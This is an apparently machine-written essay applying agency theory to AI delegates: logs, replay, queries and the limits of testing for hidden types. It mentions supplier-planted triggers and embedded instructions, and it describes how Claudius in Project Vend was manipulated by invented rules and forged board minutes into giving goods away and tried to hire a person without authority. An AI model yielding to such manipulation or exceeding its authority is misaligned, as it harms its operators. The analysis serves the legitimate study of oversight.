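# Hidden actions and hidden types when an AI agent can be logged, replayed and queried

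## Hidden action, hidden type and an AI delegate that can be queried

Agency theory is the economics of delegation. A principal has an agent make decisions on her behalf, and the two know different things. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Ross (1973) counted essentially all contracts as examples of agency, including those between employers and employees. Economists built the theory around human agents, but AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a browser or a mail account, now do some of the same work.

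Suppose a firm that makes pumps needs 10,000 bearings a month. It used to employ a buyer, but now an AI delegate writes to suppliers, reads their quotations, haggles and places the order. The firm is the principal and the delegate is the agent. The firm most likely did not build the delegate's language model; the company that trained the model, or that runs it for customers, is the provider. The firm may not know what the delegate did with the suppliers, and it may not know what sort of delegate it has taken on. Economists treat these as separate problems because they arise at different times and call for different remedies.

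### What the principal cannot see

The human buyer should collect eight quotations but stops at three because nobody is watching. The firm sees the price he got, but cannot tell whether a high price comes from his idleness or from a tight market. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard. It arises when the principal cannot see what the agent does after she hires him, and the outcome depends on his action without being fully determined by it. Arrow (1984) named it hidden action in *The Economics of Agency* and took the agent's effort as the typical case. If effort alone fixed the price, the firm could infer the buyer's effort from the price, but more effort only raises the probability of doing better than any given result.

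In economics, the first-best is the best arrangement available when the principal observes the action, and the second-best is the best available when she does not. She can improve on a contract based only on the outcome if she also has an informative signal, meaning an observation that provides information about the action that the outcome does not.

A hidden type is a lasting trait of the agent that the principal cannot see before she hires him, and the problem it causes is called adverse selection. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard example, a used car whose quality is known to the seller but not to the buyer. In its worked example, car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values his car at x and a buyer would value it at 3x/2, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars must sell at the same price p, and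 owners offer only those worth less than p to them. The average quality on offer is then p/2, and a car of that quality is worth only 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Changing the price does not help, so no car is sold. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to its literature.

The older terms, "moral hazard" and "adverse selection", come from insurance. Akerlof took "adverse selection" from insurance textbooks and noted in a footnote that Arrow's 1963 article on medical care had stressed moral hazard. Arrow later proposed "hidden action" and "hidden information" because the insurance terms fit only special cases. His hidden information is broader than hidden type because it also covers what an agent learns on the job and the principal does not. The principal may then watch everything the agent does and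 still not know whether it was the right thing to do.

Several writers have applied the two categories to AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds that a user knows too little about an AI agent's abilities before deploying it and may be unable to judge afterwards whether it did the work well and ethically. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply both categories to systems in which a person or a language model hands subtasks to other language models.

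*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) puts the two problems into one small model. The agent has a type θ and picks an action a. The job yields a random amount Z(θ, a). The client sees neither θ nor a, so the payment p can depend only on Z. The agent is left with p(Z) − c(θ, a), the payment minus the cost of the action, and will cut back on a whenever that saves more in cost than it expects to lose in payment. If the client had a record of the action, she could specify the action in the contract, but the record would not contain the agent's type.

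### The delegate as a policy

For a human being "type" is a loose word that takes in ability, honesty and a good deal else. For an AI delegate it can have an exact meaning. Let oₜ be what the delegate receives at step t (an instruction, a quotation, an error message) and aₜ what it does in reply. The history at step t is then

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ).

The delegate's policy π gives the probability π(a | h) that the delegate takes action a after history h. For each history, these probabilities sum to 1 across all actions. Suppose h consists of the order for 10,000 bearings and three quotations. The policy might assign probability 0.90 to ordering from the cheapest supplier, 0.08 to asking for a fourth quotation and 0.02 to ordering from the most expensive supplier. The policy is probabilistic because a language model ordinarily samples its output from a distribution, so the same input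 can lead to different orders.

The delegate's type is its policy π, which is determined by the model, its standing instructions and its settings. The policy covers all histories, including those that will never occur. A principal with a hidden-action problem does not know which action aₜ the delegate took at the histories that occurred. A principal with a hidden-type problem does not know π(· | h) at histories that have not occurred, including those the delegate will meet later.

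### Log, replay and query

A principal may have three distinct powers over such a delegate.

The log is the stored record of everything the delegate received and did. It records one of the possible histories, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on to the end of the job. A firm that reads it can see, without guessing from the price, that the delegate wrote to three suppliers when its instructions called for eight. But each action in the log is a single draw. If the delegate ordered from the cheapest supplier, the entry looks the same whether it does so 90 per cent of the time or 50.

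Replay means running the same model again from a point in the log. The firm restores the history hₜ, lets the delegate act, records the action and repeats. The share of runs that end in action a estimates π(a | hₜ), with a standard error of √(π(1 − π)/n) after n runs. With 400 runs and a true probability of 0.90, that error is 1.5 percentage points. The order to the most expensive supplier, which has a one in fifty chance of appearing in a single log, would appear about eight times in 400 runs. Replay therefore shows how the delegate's behaviour varies at points the log recorded. The firm can also change only one input, such as by swapping the names of two suppliers between their quotations. If the delegate's choice follows the name when it should follow the price, the firm has learned what drove the choice, which it could not have learned from the original log entry alone.

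Replay works best one step at a time. When the firm replays a whole negotiation, the delegate may depart from what it wrote the first time. From then on the firm has to simulate the supplier's replies, which may differ from those the real supplier would have given.

In a query, the firm writes a history, which need not have occurred, and records what the delegate does. For example, it can show the delegate a quotation with a secret rebate attached, or a supplier's email containing instructions addressed to purchasing software, before anything like this has happened. The firm can estimate π(· | h) at any h it thinks of by repeating the query.

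Employers can log some of what people do by keeping emails, recording calls and counting hours, though much of a buyer's work leaves no trace. They cannot replay or query a person as they can a model. Nobody can return a buyer to an earlier moment with no memory of what he did next, let alone do so hundreds of times. If he is asked to redo the job, he knows that he has done it before and suspects why he is being asked. An interview or a trial task resembles a query, but it yields only one sample of the candidate's behavior, and he usually knows that it is a test and remembers it the next time. A fresh copy of a model carries nothing over from the previous run unless someone has given it a memory.

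Employers do have slower substitutes, and Arrow describes two. An employer with many agents who face the same luck can compare them with one another, which cancels out the shared luck. An employer with only one agent can track outcomes over time. Arrow reports a result of Roy Radner's in which each period's outcome equals the agent's action plus random noise. The principal keeps a running total of the outcomes and imposes a severe penalty if it ever falls below a set line. If the line is set correctly, an agent who acts as the principal wishes will probably never be penalized, while one who keeps shirking eventually will be. Like replay, the scheme relies on repetition, but it needs many periods, during which the shirking continues, and the principal must infer the action from outcomes. Replay holds the circumstances fixed and lets the principal observe the action directly.

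### What the tests leave open

With an AI delegate, logging and replay seem to remove most of the hidden action that troubles the employer of a human agent. Hidden type seems to remain, because testing a policy can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

The first sentence is qualified with "most" partly because of Arrow's wider category, actions that the principal sees but cannot judge. A complete log reduces this problem too, because it records what the delegate received as well as what it did. The firm can open the files the delegate received, whereas it never gets the impressions a human buyer forms while walking through a supplier's plant. Reviewing those files takes time and some competence in the subject, however. Zhang and colleagues give an example from billing. Many AI services charge by the token, the fragment of a word in which language models read and write, and this rewards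 answers that are longer than the job needs. The log shows how many tokens the delegate used but not how many it needed. The firm can get some idea of that by replaying the task with an instruction to be brief and comparing the orders that result.

The second sentence comes from a remark about ordinary software. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would multiply only a negligible fraction of these pairs in its working life, but its users needed every possible result to be right because they did not know in advance which ones they would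 ask for. Testing a sample would miss whole classes of critical cases.

The asymmetry is a matter of logic. "This delegate never takes a rebate for itself" is a statement about every history. One query in which the delegate takes the rebate refutes it, just as a single counterexample kills a conjecture in mathematics, a comparison that Dijkstra (1970) drew in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*. A thousand queries in which it declines leave the statement open for all the histories that nobody tried. (They do put a limit on how often it fails on inputs drawn in the same way, which is a weaker thing to know.)

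The delegate is harder to test than the multiplier. It has far more possible inputs. Even if each word comes from a list of only a thousand, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible hundred-word emails. If the delegate's policy is random, a handful of runs does not establish how it behaves even on a history that the firm has tried. A supplier also writes part of what the delegate reads, and might gain a great deal by finding a trigger, an input feature that switches a model to behaviour it does not otherwise show. Nobody has a similar incentive to find the pair of numbers that a multiplier gets wrong.

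Taken literally, though, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay by Hillel Wayne, points out that Dijkstra himself knew that a program with a finite set of inputs can in principle be tested on all of them, and that a test does prove the absence of a bug for the inputs it covers. A firm could use this exception by having suppliers fill in a form instead of sending free text. If the form had four fields with ten permitted entries in each, there would be 10,000 possible forms, and the firm could run the delegate on every one, many times over. But the firm would give up the delegate's ability to read letters, which is largely why firms want delegates.

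Dijkstra's answer was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to write programs whose internal structure would let a reader reason from a few cases to all the rest. A principal with black-box access to a language model can only query it, so she has to rely on sampling. The nearest counterpart to Dijkstra's approach is white-box access, which also lets her inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity while it runs. But training does not structure the weights to support that kind of reasoning. Rauba and colleagues note that anyone with access can read the values, but it is hard to work out what computation they carry out together.

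## Holmström's repairman, with and without a record of his effort

Contract theory has an exact version of the claim that a log removes hidden action. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when extra information about what an agent did lets the principal write a better contract than one based on the outcome alone. One of his examples, simple enough to solve by hand, is a repairman who looks after a firm's machine. If the firm cannot see the repairman's effort, the two together lose a quarter of the welfare they could have had, by the example's measure, and a perfect record of his effort restores all of it.

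### The contract problem

The agent chooses an action a, which Holmström also calls effort. Effort and luck together produce an outcome x, a sum of money. The firm pays the agent s(x) and keeps x − s(x). The density f(x, a) gives the likelihood of each outcome x when effort is a, and more effort shifts it towards higher outcomes. The agent's utility is U(s(x)) − V(a), the value he puts on his pay minus the disutility of his effort. Each extra dollar of pay adds less to U than the one before, which makes him risk-averse, meaning he prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average.

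The firm chooses the pay schedule s, and with it the effort a it can expect, under two constraints. The participation constraint requires the agent's expected utility to be at least what he could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires a to be the agent's best choice under s, since he chooses it in private. If the firm could see a, it would not need the incentive constraint. It could reach the first-best with a forcing contract, which penalises any action other than the agreed one.

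Holmström replaces the incentive constraint with its first-order condition, which says only that the agent has nothing to gain at the margin from working slightly more or slightly less. The best schedule then satisfies

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

G is the firm's utility from money, G′ and U′ are the slopes of G and U, and fₐ is the rate at which f changes with effort. λ is the weight on the agent's utility relative to the firm's, and μ is the shadow price of the incentive constraint. For a risk-neutral firm, G′ equals 1 and the left side rises with the agent's pay. If μ were zero, the agent would earn a flat wage whatever the outcome. Holmström proves that μ is positive, so pay must rise with the ratio fₐ/f. The agent earns more than the flat wage for outcomes that harder work makes more likely, where the ratio is positive, and less where it is negative.

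In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) pointed out that the firm in this model has nothing to infer from the outcome, although the formula makes it look as if the firm is estimating effort as a statistician would. The firm knows the contract and the agent's preferences, so it can work out his effort before he starts. The ratio matters only because pay that depends on it changes what the agent wants to do. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, used the same point to explain why an employer may spend money on monitoring when everybody already knows that the employee is shirking. Without an observable record, the employer has nothing to tie the employee's pay to.

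### The repairman

The machine runs for a time x before it breaks down. This time has an exponential distribution whose mean is the repairman's effort a, so f(x, a) = (1/a)e^(−x/a). Each unit of running time earns the risk-neutral firm one unit of money. The repairman gets utility 2√w from a wage w and loses utility a² from effort a. Welfare is the firm's expected profit plus λ times the repairman's expected utility, with λ = 1/2.

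Suppose first that the firm sees his effort. It does not mind risk and he does, so it should bear all of it and pay a flat wage w. Welfare is then

a − w + ½(2√w − a²),

which is greatest at w = 1/4 and a = 1, where it equals 3/4.

If the firm cannot see the repairman's effort, a flat wage gives him no reason to work. For the exponential distribution fₐ/f = (x − a)/a², and the left side of the pay formula is √s, so the square root of his pay must be linear in the running time x, with √s(x) = k + bx. If he chooses effort a′, his expected utility is 2(k + ba′) − a′², which is greatest at a′ = b. The firm must therefore set the slope b equal to the effort a that it wants.

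That slope exposes him to luck, and the firm pays for it. The formula keeps the average of √s at λ = 1/2, just as under the flat wage, but average pay exceeds the square of that average by the variance of √s. The variance is b² times the variance of x, or a² · a² = a⁴. To get effort a the firm thus pays 1/4 + a⁴ on average, and welfare becomes

a − (1/4 + a⁴) + ½(1 − a²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4a³ + a = 1, so a = 1/2. The average of √s gives k = 1/4, so the schedule is s(x) = (1/4 + x/2)².

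| | Firm sees effort | Firm sees only the running time |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pay | 1/4 | (1/4 + x/2)² |
| Average pay | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Firm's expected profit | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Repairman's expected utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Welfare (profit plus half his utility) | 3/4 | 9/16 |

Under the second contract, the repairman earns 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time, and 25/16 if it runs four times as long as average. About 63 per cent of machines fail before the average time, so he usually earns less than the flat wage and occasionally much more. Of the 3/16 welfare loss, 1/16 is the extra pay for bearing risk and 2/16 comes from the lower effort.

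The last row holds the weight λ fixed and lets the repairman's utility change, and he is much better off unobserved. A fairer test of the record's value keeps his utility at 3/4 in both cases. A firm that sees his effort would then ask for effort of about 0.76, pay him a flat 0.44 and make a profit of about 0.32, against 0.19 without the record. The two could share this gain, although a firm with more bargaining power might keep all of it and leave him worse off than he would be without the record.

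### When a further signal is worth having

Few records are perfect. Let y be any further observation that both parties can see, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström shows that y is worthless exactly when the joint density of x and y splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

Effort appears only in h, and y only in g, so once the firm knows x, the likelihood of each value of y does not depend on the agent's effort. If the density does not split in this way, y is an informative signal, and some contract that uses it makes both parties better off. Economists call this the informativeness principle. In his lecture, Holmström gives Shavell joint credit for it. In *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979), Shavell compared fees based on the outcome alone with fees that also use imperfect information about the agent's activity.

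Burglary insurance illustrates the principle. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed deductible after a break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss is no further evidence of whether the locks were good.

A signal can be informative without being about the agent. Holmström adds to the machine a second component that the repairman does not control and that fails after k units of time on average. Take k = 3/2 and suppose the firm wants effort of 1/2 and leaves him with the same utility as before. The machine runs for 3/8 of a unit on average. If nobody can tell which component failed, the best schedule pays him (1/6 + 8x/9)² when the machine runs for x units, at an average cost of 13/36. If the failed component can be identified, he gets (1/6 + 2x/3)² when it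 was his own and (1/2 + 2x/3)² when it was the other one, at an average cost of 1/3. The firm's profit triples from 1/72 to 1/24 because his pay depends less on luck.

The first half of the proof covers a contract that uses y even though y is uninformative. For each outcome x, the firm can replace the payments that depend on y with one sure payment that gives the agent the same average utility. That average does not depend on his effort, so his incentives do not change. Because he is risk-averse, the sure payment is smaller than the average of the payments it replaces, and the firm saves the difference.

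Suppose that y is informative and the contract ignores it. At some outcomes, harder work makes certain values of y relatively more likely. The contract could raise the agent's pay slightly when one of those values occurs and lower it slightly when none does, keeping his average pay at that outcome the same. He would then gain by working harder, but he would also bear more risk. The harm from a small gamble grows with the square of its size, while the incentive grows in proportion to its size, so if the gamble is small enough, the benefit of the incentive exceeds the harm from the risk. Even a very noisy signal therefore has some value, and Holmström concludes that the most casual supervision can benefit both sides if it costs nothing.

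The principle does not give the value of a signal, but we can calculate it in the repairman's case. The cost of the risk he bears is a²/I, where I is the average of (fₐ/f)², which statisticians call Fisher information. The running time alone gives I = 1/a², so the cost is a⁴, as above. At effort 1/2, fifteen further readings, each independent and as noisy as the running time, would cut the cost from 1/16 to 1/256. Holmström suspected that the only general way to rank signals was Blackwell's order, which ranks one signal above another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. According to *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), Gjesdal showed in 1982 that a signal can be better for contracts without ranking higher in that order.

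### A perfect record

A complete log of the repairman's work would set y = a. The outcome x would then fail the test, because it adds nothing about effort that the firm doesn't already know from y. Anything else that moves the running time is luck, so his pay should no longer depend on the running time. The firm should pay him 1/4 if the record shows effort of 1, and nothing otherwise.

This is a forcing contract, which pays the agent according to some schedule if he took one specified action and pays zero if he did not. Harris and Raviv prove that a firm loses nothing by using such a contract when it observes both outcome and action. If the firm is risk-neutral, the schedule is flat. The repairman ends up with zero utility whether he works for his 1/4 or stays idle. Holmström assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, and a real firm could add a penny to the pay for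 working. Once a firm has a perfect record of effort, bonuses for results only reward luck, which runs against the common idea that better measurement should lead to more pay for performance.

A nearly perfect record does not achieve the first-best. Holmström's proof that the second-best is strictly worse requires that a small change in effort makes some observations slightly more or less likely without making any of them impossible. Under a perfect record, a reading of 0.9 is impossible if the repairman's effort was 1, so the firm can attach a severe penalty to that reading without ever punishing a repairman who did the work. Some outcomes give the same certainty without any record. If the outcome x is effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, any result below the agreed effort proves that the repairman fell short.

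The firm need not check every job. Holmström observes in a footnote that an arbitrarily small probability of checking is enough if y = a and the contract allows high penalties. The repairman saves 1 unit of utility by doing nothing. If the firm checks one job in ten, the penalty must reduce his utility by at least 10 units; if it checks one in a thousand, by at least 1,000. He then does the work, so the firm never imposes the penalty.

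The condition that penalties be high is hard to meet here. The repairman's utility from money cannot fall below zero, and losing his whole wage of 1/4 lowers that utility by only 1 unit. With one check in ten, the firm would have to pay him 25 to make the threat of losing his wage large enough, unless it had some other sanction. A known example by the economist James Mirrlees also relies on high penalties but needs no checks. If the noise in the outcome is normally distributed and punishment can lower the agent's utility without limit, a flat wage with a terrible penalty for extremely bad results can come arbitrarily close to the first-best. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic in his lecture.

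Penalties are usually milder when monitoring is imperfect. Harris and Raviv study contracts that pay according to a schedule if the monitoring result is acceptable and otherwise pay a fixed lower amount, which they interpret as dismissal. In a special case they solve in full, once the monitor's error is large enough to matter, a noisier monitor leads to a higher wage, a more lenient standard, less effort and more dismissals.

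### Where the principle needs qualifying

A record of effort does not help in some cases. If the agent does not mind effort up to the limit of what he can do, an ordinary risk-sharing contract already gets all of it. If the repairman were risk-neutral, valuing money at face value, the firm could rent him the machine for a fixed sum and let him keep what it earned. He would then choose a to maximise a − a², which also maximises the total for the two of them. Harris and Raviv prove that observing his effort could not improve on such an arrangement. They prove the same for cases where the firm can observe the luck, because it can then work out his effort from the outcome.

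Suppose that before he starts, the repairman sees how worn the gears are but the firm does not. The right effort now differs from machine to machine. Holmström finds that the pay formula then averages the ratio over everything the agent might have seen. A signal is still worthless if it is uninformative and, except by coincidence, valuable if it is informative. The forcing contract changes more. In Harris and Raviv's version of this case, it pays only if the agent took the right action for the state he saw. A record of the action alone may therefore not be enough, because the firm must also know the state or be able to deduce it from the action and the outcome. This case is important because, as Ross noted, an agent's better information about the circumstances may be the reason for hiring him.

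The most technical qualification is that Holmström replaced the incentive constraint with a first-order condition, which ensures only that the agent can't gain from a small change in effort. He may still be tempted by a large one. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) gives the example of an employee who can work on a project within the firm's expertise, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that will probably fail. A record of his hours in the office helps to detect shirking. If the pet project tempts him instead, the record has no value, because he would work the same hours on it.

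Even a signal that helps to tell the desired action from every alternative can have no value in a contract. In another example from Chaigneau and colleagues, an agent gets a good outcome half the time if he works, and three times in eight if he shirks in either of two ways. After a good outcome, the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if he worked. If he shirked in the first way, 0 is twice as likely as 1, and if he shirked in the second, 1 is twice as likely as 0. Paying more after a 1 and equally less after a 0 would make the first way of shirking less attractive and the second more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. This result depends on an exact tie between the two ways of shirking. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that, outside a set of cases with measure zero, a signal that distinguishes the desired action from all the others has value whenever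 the first-best cannot be achieved.

Holmström's later doubts were about jobs with several tasks. In his lecture, a salesman produces sales, which the firm can count exactly, and also affects its reputation, which it can hardly measure. If time spent on one task leaves less for the other, the firm should pay less for sales than they are worth to it. If reputation is essential and the firm has no measure of it, paying no commission may be best. He cites Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts without customers' knowledge. An exact record of part of the work can do harm if the firm bases strong incentives on it.

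### Which assumptions an AI delegate meets

The delegate that buys bearings satisfies the assumption behind the perfect record, because its actions are messages and calls to software tools, and a complete log therefore contains *a* itself. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a principal-agent model of personal AI agents, treats effort as a single hidden number. It acknowledges that real behaviour has many parts, such as which tool the agent calls, how often it retries, how much of its memory it consults and whether it asks the user. A log can list all of these, so they stay hidden only from a principal who keeps no log or does not read it.

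Both parties must observe Holmström's y, and contract theorists usually require that it also be verifiable. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this means that the parties can write enforceable contracts on the outcome. A log on the firm's own servers is enough for supervising the delegate, but in a dispute with the provider, the provider would have to accept the log too.

Private signals are less of a problem for the firm than they would be with a repairman, because the log also records what the delegate received during the job. A firm competent to judge can therefore check the action against the state, as Harris and Raviv's contract requires. This does not apply to what the model learned in training, which the log does not contain.

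The qualification by Chaigneau and colleagues applies to summaries of the log. A buyer's possible actions have no natural order from less effort to more, so a slight change of effort means little. Like the hours in the office, the number of suppliers the delegate contacted exposes laziness but not favouritism towards one supplier. The full log distinguishes all of these actions. But a firm that scores the delegate on price alone recreates the salesman's problem, however much other data it has stored.

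The assumption that effort is costly fits a language model less well, because the model does not tire or pay for the computing it uses. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses which model and how many tokens to use on the task, and weighs the expense. In practice, a company pays the bill and has the interest in spending less. If collecting eight quotations is no more costly to the delegate than collecting three, the case resembles costless effort, and the firm might only need to instruct it to collect eight.

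It might not be, because training can still produce a policy that stops at three. Rauba and colleagues argue that because developers train such agents to optimise an objective, it is natural to model them as utility-maximisers, often more so than it is for people. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that language models' behaviour responds to contracts, to whether others can observe them, and to framing. These findings about behaviour do not establish that a model can be made worse off.

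That affects both ways a firm deals with a human agent's self-interest, which are making the agent bear the losses and penalising it for what monitoring finds. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* assumes risk neutrality, which in Harris and Raviv's model would make monitoring unnecessary. But their solution has the agent pay a fixed rent and bear the losses, and a delegate has no money of its own to do this or to pay a penalty for a bad log entry. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* claims only that a policy which takes in its tenure, memory and role can behave as if it had a stake in its future, not that the model has a subjective one. A threat is therefore an input to the policy and deters only if the policy responds to it, so the footnote about rare checks does not carry over as it stands.

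The firm can replace a forcing contract more directly with software that blocks any order until eight quotations are on file. Rauba and colleagues count such limits on what the agents can bring about as one of two remedies for agency problems among AI systems, alongside incentives. The limit works whether or not the delegate cares about anything, and the firm can enforce it without settling what the delegate intended. They point out that the firm could not reliably infer that intention even by observing the model's internal states.

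The assumption in Holmström's lecture that fits an AI delegate worst is that principal and agent, when they sign, know each other's utility functions and hold the same beliefs about how effort affects outcomes. This makes the repairman's case one of pure moral hazard and lets the firm predict his response to any contract it offers. A firm that takes on an AI delegate has no such knowledge. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) classes a pre-trained model's degree of alignment as a hidden characteristic, its term for a hidden type. For the bearings firm, the delegate's policy is the equivalent of the repairman's utility function, and a log of past jobs is not enough to establish what that policy is.

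## What complete records settle: Claude's shop and the Hugging Face incident

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, but hidden action is very unlikely to be the reason, because a log could record nearly everything Claude did.

### A shop run by Claude

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius managed it for about a month. Claudius had standing instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, write emails, change prices and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the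 shelves and also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Claudius also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The owners therefore had a fuller record of its work than it did, although an agent usually knows more about its work than the principal does.

The record contains many bad deals. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee's joking request for a tungsten cube started a craze for metal cubes, which Claudius priced without research and sold below cost. Employees talked it into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned giving Anthropic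 employees a 25 per cent discount when they made up 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. Anthropic's chart shows the shop's net value falling most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

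The shop did better in its second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that showed what each item cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

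Claudius still pursued strange deals. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and a second AI agent supervising it were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.

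Outsiders did more damage. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a Claudius in its newsroom for three weeks, and To Vima carries the newspaper's account. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. All prices then went to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. A second version, with the newer model and the supervising agent, resisted at first, but everything became free again after a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's powers.

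### Whether a contract could have helped

If a human manager quoted prices without looking up what the goods cost, his employer would suspect laziness and might tie his pay to the shop's profit. That would not have helped with Claudius. Nothing in the record suggests that it saved itself anything by skipping the research, and its concessions benefited the customers. Anthropic suspects that training, which rewards helpfulness, led Claudius to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. It rates the instruction to check before quoting among the most effective changes.

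One change did resemble an incentive scheme. To put more pressure on Claudius to perform, Anthropic gave it a chief executive, a supervising agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it tended to give way in the same situations.

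These figures are weak evidence about the effect of any single remedy, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same months, and employees were growing tired of pressing for deals.

Economists' models could still apply to an AI that earns no wage. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, expect that AI systems will mostly work for people because that is their default behaviour. They think this makes little difference to the models, since another resource the AI cares about, such as computing time, could replace money. This substitution works only for an AI that wants more of something and can keep what it gets. They acknowledge part of this difficulty in a footnote, noting that a system whose owner switches it off after a task has little chance to carry gains forward. Claudius gave away tungsten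 even though its instructions had included a threat of bankruptcy from the first day.

Economists usually measure the cost of delegation by the agency rent, the amount an agent can extract beyond the minimum needed to get the work done. Carlier and Davidson warn that this measure is too narrow for AI, because a principal can suffer harm that never becomes the agent's gain. In the shop, for example, the owner lost the revenue when the newsroom's prices went to zero, but Claudius extracted no rent.

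A reader of Carlier and Davidson's essay replied that "contract" is best taken as a metaphor, since people will mostly delegate to AI by setting its motives. On this view, such a contract enforces itself because the system acts on the motives it has. Carlier and Davidson answered that agency models put the agent's motives in its utility function and treat the contract's enforceability as a separate background assumption. Their distinction fits the shop well. In Holmström's model, the agent's preferences are fixed and the firm chooses a pay schedule to suit them. When Anthropic rewrote Claudius's instructions or replaced the model, it changed the policy itself, which is closer to hiring a different manager than to offering the old one better terms. Such a "contract" needs no court, but it may not be the one the developer meant to write, as when Anthropic asked for profit and Claudius was generous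 instead.

Carlier and Davidson's essay had called agency models brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can overturn the results. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one can make this complaint about any theory in any field, and that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI differs radically from the cases economists have already studied. The results from the shop partly support him. Firms have long used procedures, separate roles and approval by a second person as remedies, and Anthropic found that procedures and a clear division of work helped. Approval by Cash helped little, but a human still had to make every purchase because Anthropic never gave Claudius a means of payment.

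Optimal delegation seems the natural branch of agency theory for a delegate like Claudius. It leaves out wages and is about how far the principal should restrict the agent's choices. Carlier and Davidson doubt that it will help with AI, because it assumes that the restrictions hold.

### Was it a rule or an accident?

Suppose the log of a shop like this one contains 2,000 discount requests, 20 of which the delegate granted against its instructions. At least two different policies could have produced that log. Under one, every request has a 1 per cent chance of success. Under another, 20 requests contained something that always works, such as an appeal to a company rule, and the remaining 1,980 had no chance.

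If the owner replays one of the 20 concessions 100 times, the delegate will repeat it about once if it was an accident, and nearly every time if it followed a rule. For accidents spread over all requests, she might install software that blocks any discount above a set size. For a rule, she should look for what the 20 requests have in common and change the instructions on that point. Reading the log alone would mislead her, because she picks out a concession for being bad, and a bad decision looks typical of the delegate whether or not it was.

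Even a rare accident can do harm when customers can try again. If each request has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a customer who asks 140 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76 per cent. In practice the attempts are not independent, because the model reads the earlier arguments and refusals before each reply. One *Journal* reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius, trying to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it declared a free-for-all. Her last message might have worked on its own, or the long conversation might have made Claudius more likely to concede. To find out, one could restore the conversation after 20, 60, 100 and 140 messages, make her final request at each point, and see how the share of concessions changes.

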